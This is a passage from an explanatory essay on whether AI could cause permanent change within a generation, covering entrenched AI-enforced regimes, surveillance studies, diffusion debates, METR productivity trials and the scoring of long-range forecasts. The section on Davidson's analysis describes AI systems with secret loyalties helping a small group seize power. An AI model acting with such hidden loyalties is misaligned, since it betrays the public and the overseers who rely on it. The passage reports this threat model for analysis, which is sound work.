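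Other countries are an obstacle to any permanent regime. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead if AI speeds up AI development. If two countries' capabilities double every year, a six-month lead makes one country 1.4 times as capable as the other, and that ratio stays the same. If progress accelerates until capabilities double every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. But the trailing country might steal the technology or attack before the gap grew too wide.

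A world of several powers could also become fixed, either because defence became much easier than attack or because countries built AI systems to enforce their treaties. Past defensive advantages, such as those from castles and trenches, ended when attackers found ways around them. MacAskill accepts this, but thinks a defensive advantage could last once people had invented nearly everything that could be invented.

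Sceptics can point out that almost nothing in history has stayed fixed and that rulers who promised permanence were wrong. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles. This is a fair reply to the claim that past change guarantees future change. But the ball settles because friction slows it, whereas AI would at first speed society up. MacAskill himself expects new weapons and persuasive new ideologies in that period. These would give rulers more reason to entrench themselves, but would also make entrenchment harder.

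### Has surveillance made governments last longer?

Governments can already put the surveillance part of this argument into practice. East Germany's secret police had about one spy for every 66 citizens, a workforce that most dictatorships could never recruit. AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching a population, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), and democracies also use AI for surveillance.

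Some of the best evidence that such surveillance works comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared reports of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software. Police bought more of it in the quarter after unrest. Testing whether the software reduced later unrest was harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used changes in the weather. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had a smaller effect in places where police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference.

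Police forces with more of this technology later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. Police spending on repression also funded innovation. Two years after their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, AI firms had produced about 49% more software products, including commercial ones. This could help a regime keep its technological lead. But Beraja and colleagues measured local unrest, not the survival of the regime, and they say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

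Frantz and colleagues studied the survival of dictatorships directly, using an index of digital repression that includes monitoring social media, filtering websites and shutting down the internet. The chance that a dictatorship faced any protest in a given year was 4 to 6 percentage points lower, from a base of 58%, for each extra unit on the index (slightly more than one standard deviation). Cambodia's government, for instance, blocked Facebook and created a "Cyber War Team" after the disputed election of 2013. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, though the government had also used brute force.

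The results on whether digital repression helps regimes survive are mixed. The average risk of collapse was 3.7% a year. When the researchers compared regimes with one another, an extra unit of digital repression was associated with a risk 1.3 percentage points lower, but the result was not statistically significant under other methods. When they followed the same regimes over time, more digital repression made almost no difference.

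Even at the lower of the two yearly risks, a regime is far from permanent. At a yearly risk of 3.7%, a regime has a 39% chance of lasting 25 years and a 2% chance of lasting a century. At 2.4%, the chances are 54% and 9%. To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.01%.

These figures are weak evidence about today's AI, since the data end in 2017 and the index includes crude methods such as internet shutdowns. They may also understate how much repression helps a regime survive. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) describes a model in which governments base their level of repression on what they expect their opponents to do. If the most threatened governments repress most, they may fall quite often even though repression helps them.

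Surveillance can also protect rulers from their own officials. Frantz and colleagues report that China's government often leaves complaints about local corruption online because they show how local officials are performing. But people still run the surveillance, and some of them could turn against the ruler. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe wouldn't have this weakness, so we can't use present evidence on surveillance to estimate how long such an institution would last.

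### Could it happen within 25 years?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that permanent institutions will become possible, but they say little about how likely such institutions are and give no date for them. One of their arguments is that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of this happening would be 63% within a thousand years but only 2.5% within 25. Even if the argument is right about the distant future, it gives hardly any support to a forecast for 2051.

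MacAskill goes further and calls it "reasonably likely" that events in our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of artificial general intelligence at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. These forecasts don't cover what rulers would do with the technology. He relies mainly on history for that, since people with power have usually tried to keep it.

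His only number for permanence concerns how widely possible futures differ in value. He expects the variance to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That could mean a one-in-three chance that people settle everything important, or near certainty that they settle some of it, so it isn't the same as a one-in-three chance of permanent dictatorship. The forecast also covers the 74 years left in the century, about three times as long as a generation.

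Tom Davidson co-wrote a 2025 Forethought analysis of how small groups could use AI to seize power. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years at about 10%. He would have put the chance of a coup at about 2% based on existing political trends alone. He worries about AI systems that are openly loyal to a head of state, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI. Any of these could let a few people carry out a coup without the many helpers it has usually needed.

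Davidson's 10% is a guess at the chance that someone seizes power, and keeping power forever is much harder. If a quarter of such coups led to a regime that nobody could ever remove, the chance of such a regime starting in the United States within 30 years would be 2.5%. Davidson doesn't estimate that fraction. He describes a scenario in which China's leader uses AI to make the country a dictatorship indefinitely, but he gives it no probability. Companies and governments could lower the chance of a coup, for example by letting outsiders check AI systems for secret loyalties.

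The new rulers might also turn on one another. Davidson would prefer rule by ten people to rule by one, because ten would have to compromise. But each of the ten would have reason to want sole control of the AI systems. Having loyal AI systems would not end that struggle until it was clear which ruler they obeyed.

A permanent regime could begin within a generation without anyone being able to tell, by the end of that generation, that it was permanent. If a government took power in 2035 and followed MacAskill's schedule, its first 10 years would end in 2045 and the next 20 in 2065. In 2051 it would have ruled for 16 years, which is less time than many ordinary dictatorships have lasted.

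## Why do others expect slow and manageable change?

Most of the ways AI could cause permanent change require firms, governments or armies to hand it a large share of their work. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that this handover will take decades, even if AI improves fast.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They don't expect the change to be small, and they predict that people's jobs will increasingly consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Their opponents expect superintelligence to remake the world soon, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the same month.

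### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to economic effect into four steps. The table follows Narayanan's slides from a World Bank conference talk on *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Step | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
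| Products | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much users gain | AI can do a task, but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Success at one step can be a poor guide to the next. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay published by Second Thoughts, describes a tool for predicting sepsis made by the health software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A better model might have caught more cases with fewer false alarms, but somebody would still have had to try it on real patients to find out.

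The need to learn from real use also slows invention. AlphaZero, a chess program, became better than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to put cars on real roads, see what went wrong and try again. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to be more like driving than chess. Companies keep much of what they know secret or never write it down, and societies won't let AI run rapid experiments on patients or economic policy.

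Adaptation is the least predictable step, because it often requires many people to agree. In September 2025 the pair's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, gave the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. Competition can also cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many arguments, the case may not end any sooner.

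Their most contentious claim is that better AI won't remove these limits, because many of them lie outside the AI. A system that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for a drug trial or a change in the law. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but in 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. That judgement predates the coding agents developers now use, so it carries little weight today, but the argument about outside limits doesn't depend on it.

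### How long did electricity take?

The best-known evidence for slow diffusion is the economic historian Paul David's 1990 comparison of computers with electric power. The first central power stations opened in 1881, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied slightly more than half by the early 1920s, when the productivity gains came, about 40 years after the first stations opened. The gains depended on rearranging whole factories, and many owners saw no reason to replace their steam-driven factories early while they still worked well.

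It is unclear which year to start from when counting a similar period for AI. Forty years from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 would end in 2062, after the generation considered here, but forty years from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would end in 2052, within it. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that change will take "decades" even if a forecast of transformation by 2051 also came true.

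Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. But this lag covers only the time until a country begins to use a technology, not the further time until most firms use it well. Chatbots reached most countries within months, so the 45-year average is a poor estimate for AI. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that adoption lags had shrunk while countries had grown further apart in how intensively they used new technologies. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning against mistaking access for diffusion.

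### Why early gains can be hard to see

New ways of working cost money before they bring benefits, and national statistics capture the cost better than the benefits. As a result, measured productivity first dips and then climbs, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units of goods a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. When they return, everyone is 20% more productive than before the redesign, so output rises to 120. Measured productivity is now a third higher than in the redesign year, but the real improvement is 20%. The statistics therefore understate progress during the redesign and overstate it afterwards.

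Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been about 16% higher if the measure had included the uncounted investment that went with computers and software.

Both camps can use the J-curve. It explains why a powerful technology might do little for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it also means that weak productivity figures today don't show that AI is weak. A useless technology would produce the same dip, so the J-curve can be misused to explain away any disappointing result. Forecasters who rely on it should say how long the dip will last and check whether firms that have finished reorganising do better than those that haven't started.

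### Could AI install itself?

*Lab vs. Life* suggests that supporters of fast timelines would reply that AI might adapt to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to adapt the job to them. On this view, sufficiently general AI might do what an electric motor couldn't: plan a factory's new layout, connect itself to the firm's old software and train the staff. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

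So far, people have done much of the work of installing AI. OpenAI, for example, has sent engineers to work with the machinery maker John Deere and directly with farmers on tasks such as pesticide recommendations. If customers stopped needing such help, that would be good evidence that change will be fast.

Some barriers to adoption can disappear quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a sign of slow diffusion. But they also report that use rose dramatically after a small change to the product, when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

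However, an AI can't grant itself a medical licence or accept legal liability, so installing itself would shorten product design and learning much more than changes to law.

Competition could push firms past the remaining obstacles, but this would take time. *Lab vs. Life* cites Uber, which disregarded taxi laws, as a model for startups that might outcompete more careful rivals. If firms built around AI had 1% of a market of constant size and grew by 50% a year, they would need almost ten years to reach half of it. At 25% a year, they would need about 17. On these assumptions, competition could transform an industry well within a generation, but probably not within five years.

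### Do people use AI widely, or a lot?

AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on how you measure it. According to Anthropic (2025), 40% of US employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and the internet took about five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that 88% of organisations in one survey used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025. That figure includes companies where only one department drafts emails with AI as well as companies that depend on it throughout.

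A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Labour productivity rose by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points as a result, which amounts to assuming that AI made those hours 25% more productive. If AI were used for a quarter of all work hours with the same gain, productivity would rise by about 6%.

Those figures no longer reflect current use, because they predate the common use of coding agents. The distinction between how many people use AI and how many hours they use it still matters. In the same survey, generative AI appeared to have spread faster than personal computers, but a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and its owner may have used it for many more hours. What people use AI for also matters. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, often to transcribe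 notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

### What happened to the developers who got slower?

Experiments can show whether AI helps once people use it. In one of the largest early studies, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%. Beginners gained the most. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that experiments generally show larger effects than labour-market data. A likely reason is that firms still have to reorganise, train people and decide which uses of AI to allow.

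A trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, seemed to show instead that AI slowed programmers down. From February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers brought their own tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Many people have since cited the result as evidence that AI doesn't help experts.

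METR's earlier study of developers no longer describes current tools. METR (2026) reports that in a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to join rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have deterred some developers for reasons unrelated to AI.

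*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, reports a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. This fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks were the ones where AI would have helped most.

Even the follow-up may be out of date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in February that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR doubts that the gains are that large. Its own staff, who know that people have misjudged such gains before, gave the lowest answers of any group. Epoch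 AI found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor to OpenAI's Codex software produced more than an experienced developer could alone in 24 hours.

By 2026, the dispute had moved from whether AI speeds up programming to how much that changes the rest of the job. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software work as a sandwich: people decide what to build, someone or something writes the code, and people test the result and take responsibility for it. AI has compressed the middle layer. In a study of 100,000 developers, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

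The second number can be so much smaller because coding is only part of a developer's work. Earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI cut coding time to zero and changed nothing else, a developer at the low end would become about 10% more productive, and one at the high end about 156%. If coding took up 23% of the time, the gain would be about 30%. By the same calculation, a programmer who really works three times as fast must be getting help with more than coding.

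The weak point of the sandwich argument is that AI may become more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor say that deciding and delivering have resisted automation for reasons other than AI's lack of ability. Yet one of their reasons for keeping people in charge of delivery is that today's AI is too unreliable to ship important code without checks. They answer that if AI improves, societies can still choose to hold people accountable through law and professional norms. They may be right, but the limit on speed would then be a choice that a country or company could make differently.

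So far, labour market data fit the expectation of slow, manageable change better than predictions of mass layoffs. Employment of software engineers is still growing, though by one estimate it is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

### Who would manage the change?

Slow diffusion makes change manageable only if people use the extra time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor think the long path from a new model to its effects offers many chances to intervene. But in an essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that the US federal government is bad at ordinary policymaking and has done little to prepare. This is a serious problem for their forecast that change will be manageable. The same weakness that keeps the government from replacing its air traffic control system may slow AI down and also keep the government from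 guiding it.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a criminal can misuse AI without reorganising a company, so their argument that institutions adopt AI slowly doesn't cover cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also wouldn't rule out a coup by a small group that used AI systems in place of soldiers. To deal with misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, which is the ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools and hospitals find security holes before attackers do.

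They expect AI knowledge to spread too quickly for any country to hold a lasting lead, whereas MacAskill expects faster progress to widen the leader's advantage. If they are right, a regime is less likely to become permanent, because one with strong rivals is easier to remove.

### Slow change can be permanent, and fast change can be undone

Change can be slow and still practically irreversible, as electrification was, but both camps tend to treat speed as the main issue. The obstacles that slowed electrification may even have helped make it last. By the time American factories got the full benefit of electric motors, their owners had built new plants around them, and the old steam-driven plants were going out of use.

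AI could follow the same path. A company can easily withdraw a chatbot after a few days because its staff remember how to work without it, but going back is harder once the company has spent 15 years rewriting its procedures and the people who knew the old ones have retired. The investments that produce the J-curve's early dip also make it harder to go back. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a sudden economic leap either, and it could happen even if AI is a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

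Individuals may become attached to AI more quickly than organisations do. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That is a strong preference, but the developer could presumably still work without AI.

Kokotajlo's team now offers an example of fast change that is meant to stay reversible. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, but the plan spreads power widely. It is doubtful that a country could return to full employment after that, because people might quickly lose skills and bargaining power. Still, the plan requires governments to work at keeping the change reversible, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change would be stronger if it included this requirement.

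### What should look different by 2031?

The two camps agree on more than their reputations suggest. In November 2025, Kapoor and co-authors from both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They expected existing benchmarks to be largely solved by 2028. Unless strong artificial general intelligence arrived first, they also expected AI to keep failing at some routine tasks, and to remain unsuitable where errors are unacceptable, until at least 2029. High benchmark scores or mistakes on routine tasks in the next two years therefore won't show which side is right.

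Their expectations differ on other points.

| | Slow change | Rapid change |
|---|---|---|
| Once AI automates AI research | Products and adoption still advance at human speed | Progress accelerates sharply, with radical change by about 2035 |
| Office jobs | Demand for software engineers holds up and may grow | Amodei says AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2031 at the latest |
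| Important decisions | Firms keep people in control because mistakes are costly | Firms and governments quickly give AI more autonomy |
| Forecasting elections | AI doesn't meaningfully beat trained teams of people | Human forecasters have no special reason to be near the limit |

Both predictions in the second row could be partly right, because beginners could lose their jobs while total demand for engineers grew. The last row is the easiest to check, since AI systems and human teams can forecast the same elections. If the AI systems forecast better, that would refute one of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, but it wouldn't show that the economy was about to change quickly.

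Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it automates more than half of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that both had happened and still expect AI to take decades to spread. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes testing whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

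The clearest evidence would come from fields where AI has to pass through all four steps. If hospitals and insurers in 2031 need only months to turn a new model into routine practice, the slow spread of earlier technologies will be a poor guide to the following 20 years. If AI companies have automated most of their own research by then and hospitals still need a decade to adopt a new model, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the economy, at least up to that date. They don't claim to know what comes after the world they describe.

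## How must a forecast be worded before it can be scored?

Long-range forecasts are often worded in ways that make them impossible to score, which could be a problem for anyone judging today's AI forecasts in 2050. When Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in old forecasts, it found many too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another from that year predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew for most of that period, so the forecast's accuracy depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

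A much better forecast, from 1980, put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast gave neither a range nor a probability, so whether it was right depends on how much error the reader allows.

### What does a scorable forecast contain?

A forecaster has to name a quantity that somebody measures, a threshold, a date and a source for the data. The forecast also needs a probability, since words like "likely" mean very different things to different people. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but poorly calibrated if they gave each one 90%.

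The forecast also needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for declaring it right or wrong. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use the "clairvoyance test", under which a question is ready only if a clairvoyant who can see the whole future wouldn't have to ask what it means. The researchers admit that they failed this test when they asked experts how likely various countries were to declare officially that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. People could still dispute what counts as a formally declared nuclear power.

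Small wording errors can have the same effect. Karger and colleagues asked what share of US wealth the richest 10% of individuals would own, but the details below the question referred to households. The two shares can differ, and they acknowledge the mistake in a footnote.

Forecasts of irreversible change from AI need two further parts. A persistence clause specifies how long the change must last and how much recovery would count as reversing it. A causal test specifies how to decide whether AI caused the change. Without these, someone who predicted permanent unemployment from AI could look right because of a deep recession in 2050.

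### One claim, three questions

Suppose a forecaster says, "AI will permanently end most human work within a generation." The forecaster has to specify whether "work" means jobs, hours or tasks. The labour force participation rate of Americans aged 25 to 54 is a reasonable measure. Few people of that age are students or pensioners, so population ageing affects this rate much less than it affects the rate for everyone aged 16 and over, which Karger and colleagues used.

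*BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that 80.7% of Americans of prime working age had a job in November 2026. The participation rate is a few points higher because it also counts people looking for work. If most work ended, the employment rate should fall to less than half its present level, so 40% is a fair threshold. The claim then becomes three questions.

| Question | Resolves "yes" if | Probability, given "yes" to the questions above | Running product |
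|---|---|---|---|
| Level | The average participation rate for 2050 is below 40% | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Cause | A panel of economists finds that AI caused more than half of the fall since 2026 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Persistence | The yearly average stays below 60% in every year from 2051 to 2060 | 0.6 | 0.14 |

The probabilities are only illustrations, and 0.3 is bold. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave only about a 14% chance that participation among all adults would be below 45% in 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress.

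These questions still don't capture everything the original sentence might mean. US statisticians count people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week, so AI could cut the working week to five hours without changing the participation rate. The rate also includes people looking for work, so it would stay high if AI took most jobs and people kept applying for the rest. A question about hours worked per person would cover both cases. If the forecast is about all of humanity, it also needs similar questions for other countries.

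### Will the data still exist?

The participation rate comes from a monthly survey of households that has run for decades but has no figures for October 2025. The US government shut down that autumn, and interviewers did not collect the missing answers later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. Nobody can therefore resolve a question about participation in that month or the average for that quarter. The bureau planned to calculate an average for the whole year from the other 11 months, so it is better to word questions in terms of yearly averages and specify how many months they must include. The survey also had its lowest response rate on record in November 2025, when only 64.0% of households responded.

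People may also stop trusting a data source. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a disappointing jobs report. She later said there was no conspiracy behind the missing October data. Still, a forecast for 2050 that will be scored with an agency's data relies on that agency staying independent through about six more presidential terms.

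Revisions cause a less obvious problem. Each year the bureau adopts new population estimates but doesn't correct its older figures to match. Berger explains that the official figures therefore show the US labour force shrinking by a million over the past year, while an experimental series that corrects the older figures shows it growing by 337,000. These breaks affect totals more than rates, but a question should still specify which version of the data will be used to score it.

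One of Karger and colleagues' questions depends on future editions of a study of AI use at work. If nobody repeats the study, a panel of experts will choose a substitute. The level question could use the same rule. It also needs a rule for bizarre outcomes. Karger and colleagues told people to enter a participation rate of 0% if they expected no population to be left. By that rule, human extinction would count as the end of work, so a forecaster who doesn't want that should exclude extinction.

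### Who decides whether AI was the cause?

Forecasters can estimate AI's effect on participation in advance by comparing two hypothetical scenarios. Karger and colleagues did this with their slow and rapid scenarios, and attributed about 60% of the fall in the rapid one to AI. In 2050, statistics will show what participation is, but not what it would have been without AI.

A panel of economists could resolve the causal claim by voting in 2051 on whether participation would have fallen less than half as far if AI had stayed as capable as it was in 2026. The question would have to specify in advance how the panel is chosen, perhaps by lot from a list that both sides accept. It would pass the clairvoyance test, since a clairvoyant would only need to see the vote. But forecasters would then be predicting economists' opinions as well as the economy, and the economists might all make the same mistake.

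The wording also has to cover indirect causes. Suppose AI makes the country so rich that the government pays everyone a comfortable income, and most people choose to stop working. By the panel's test, AI caused the fall in employment, because people would otherwise have kept their jobs. But a forecaster who meant that machines would force people out of work would not consider the forecast correct.

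### How much does "permanently" take away?

The persistence question uses a higher threshold (60%) than the level question (40%). If both used 40%, a rise from 39.9% to 40.1% would count as a recovery. At 60%, people would have regained almost half of what they had lost. If the figure stayed below 60% for ten years, that would show that the change had lasted, but not that people had been unable to reverse it.

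The probability of the whole claim is

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144

or about 14%. Requiring AI to be the main cause takes away 6 percentage points, and requiring the change to last takes away almost 10 more. A forecaster who says "30%" and is really thinking only of the fall in participation has therefore more than doubled the probability of the full claim. Someone who does believe the whole sentence at 30%, and accepts the other two probabilities, has to give the fall itself 62.5%.

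The multiplication works only if each probability assumes that the earlier answers were "yes". The chance that participation stays low for ten years may be quite different after a fall caused by AI than after one caused by a war, because employers usually want workers again when a war ends.

The last figures needed to resolve these questions would appear in 2061, when a forecaster who is 35 now would be 70. Until then, somebody has to preserve the questions and probabilities and hold the money for the panel. Open Philanthropy found that many long-range forecasting exercises seem to have had no concrete plan for checking the results, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard.

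### How do scoring rules reward honesty?

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score has this property. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

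q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.30 if they state 100%.

Scoring by the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, can reward exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Because lower scores are better, forecasters who understood this rule would stop admitting doubt.

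The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 90% scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. It differs from the Brier score mainly when something happens that forecasters thought nearly impossible. Suppose one person gives a permanent world dictatorship a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost 1.00, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who said 0% would get an infinitely bad score, which no other forecasts could offset. The logarithmic score therefore suits forecasts of rare catastrophes better, provided that forecasters avoid 0% and 100%.

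A score means little without a baseline. Anyone can look accurate by predicting that the world will still have more than 5 billion people in ten years, and perfectly calibrated by giving heads a 50% chance on every coin toss. Open Philanthropy suggests comparing forecasts with those from a simple method, such as continuing the previous trend or polling educated people who aren't specialists.

The choice of baseline matters most when change is rare. If only 5 of 100 possible changes happen, someone who gives each a 0% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.05. A forecaster who scores 0.06 does much better than someone who always says 50%, which scores 0.25, but slightly worse than someone who always predicts no change. Tetlock and colleagues therefore chose kinds of events in which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, so that "no change" is a baseline that is hard but possible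 to beat. For the level question, a suitable baseline might give a collapse in participation a 1% chance. If participation stays near its present level, that baseline will score 0.0001 and the forecaster who said 30% will score 0.09.

### How do yearly risks add up?

Some forecasts concern an event that could happen in any year, such as a coup, instead of a level on a fixed date. If the event has the same probability p each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

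1 − (1 − p)^T

If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within 25 years is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts that people use instead of this calculation. Some add up the yearly risks, which gives 50% over 25 years, which is too high, and an impossible 120% over 60 years. Others average the yearly risks, which gives 2%, the risk for a single year.

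People can also base a forecast on an impression, such as that a government is aggressive, and barely adjust the probability for longer periods. They might give an event a 50% chance within 5 years and a 60% chance within either 10 years or 25 years. If the risk were constant, 50% in 5 years would imply 75% in 10 and 97% in 25. Asking for probabilities by several dates is an easy way to expose such answers.

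But answers that don't follow the formula aren't always mistakes. The yearly risk may rise as AI improves, in which case the forecaster has to multiply together the different yearly chances of avoiding the event. Uncertainty about the rate can also make an answer differ from the formula. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 4% a year, if AI becomes very capable, or zero, if it doesn't, the average is 2% a year. But the chance over 25 years is 32%, rather than the 40% that a constant 2% risk would give, because there is a 50% chance that the event never happens.

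### How much can one outcome prove?

The outcome of the level question, after a 25-year wait, would be only weak evidence about which of two forecasters had the better estimate. Suppose one answers 60% and the other 30%. If participation collapses, the evidence favours the first by two to one, the ratio of their probabilities, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now be 67% confident that the first had the better estimate. If participation doesn't collapse, the evidence favours the second by 70 to 40, which is weaker still.

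Scoring more questions helps show which of two forecasters is more accurate, but the evidence builds slowly. If the true probability is always 60%, it takes about 16 independent questions on average before the results favour a forecaster who says 60% over one who says 30% by twenty to one. If the true probability is always 70%, it takes about 140 to favour a forecaster who says 70% over one who says 60% by the same margin.

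A claim about permanent change therefore needs many linked questions, for example about participation in 2035 and 2040, about other countries and about particular professions. The answers won't be fully independent. If AI progress stalls in 2030, dozens of forecasts of mass unemployment could fail for the same reason, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. Questions about different steps in the argument, such as whether people who lose their jobs find new ones, are more informative than the same question repeated for ten similar countries. Because feedback on long-run questions is slow, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also propose scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments.

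### What if people act on the forecast?

A forecast can change what it predicts, a property known as reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The chip industry then based its plans on it, and firms knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of rapid AI progress could also help make themselves true by attracting money and researchers.

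A warning can help prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a forecaster thinks participation has a 50% chance of collapsing if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it taxes AI heavily by 2035. If the forecaster also gives the tax a 50% chance, the overall probability of collapse is 30%. The warning alarms voters, the government introduces the tax, and participation stays high. The forecaster then has a Brier score of 0.09, while a sceptic who said 2% has a nearly perfect 0.0004. The sceptic scores better even if participation would have collapsed without the tax.

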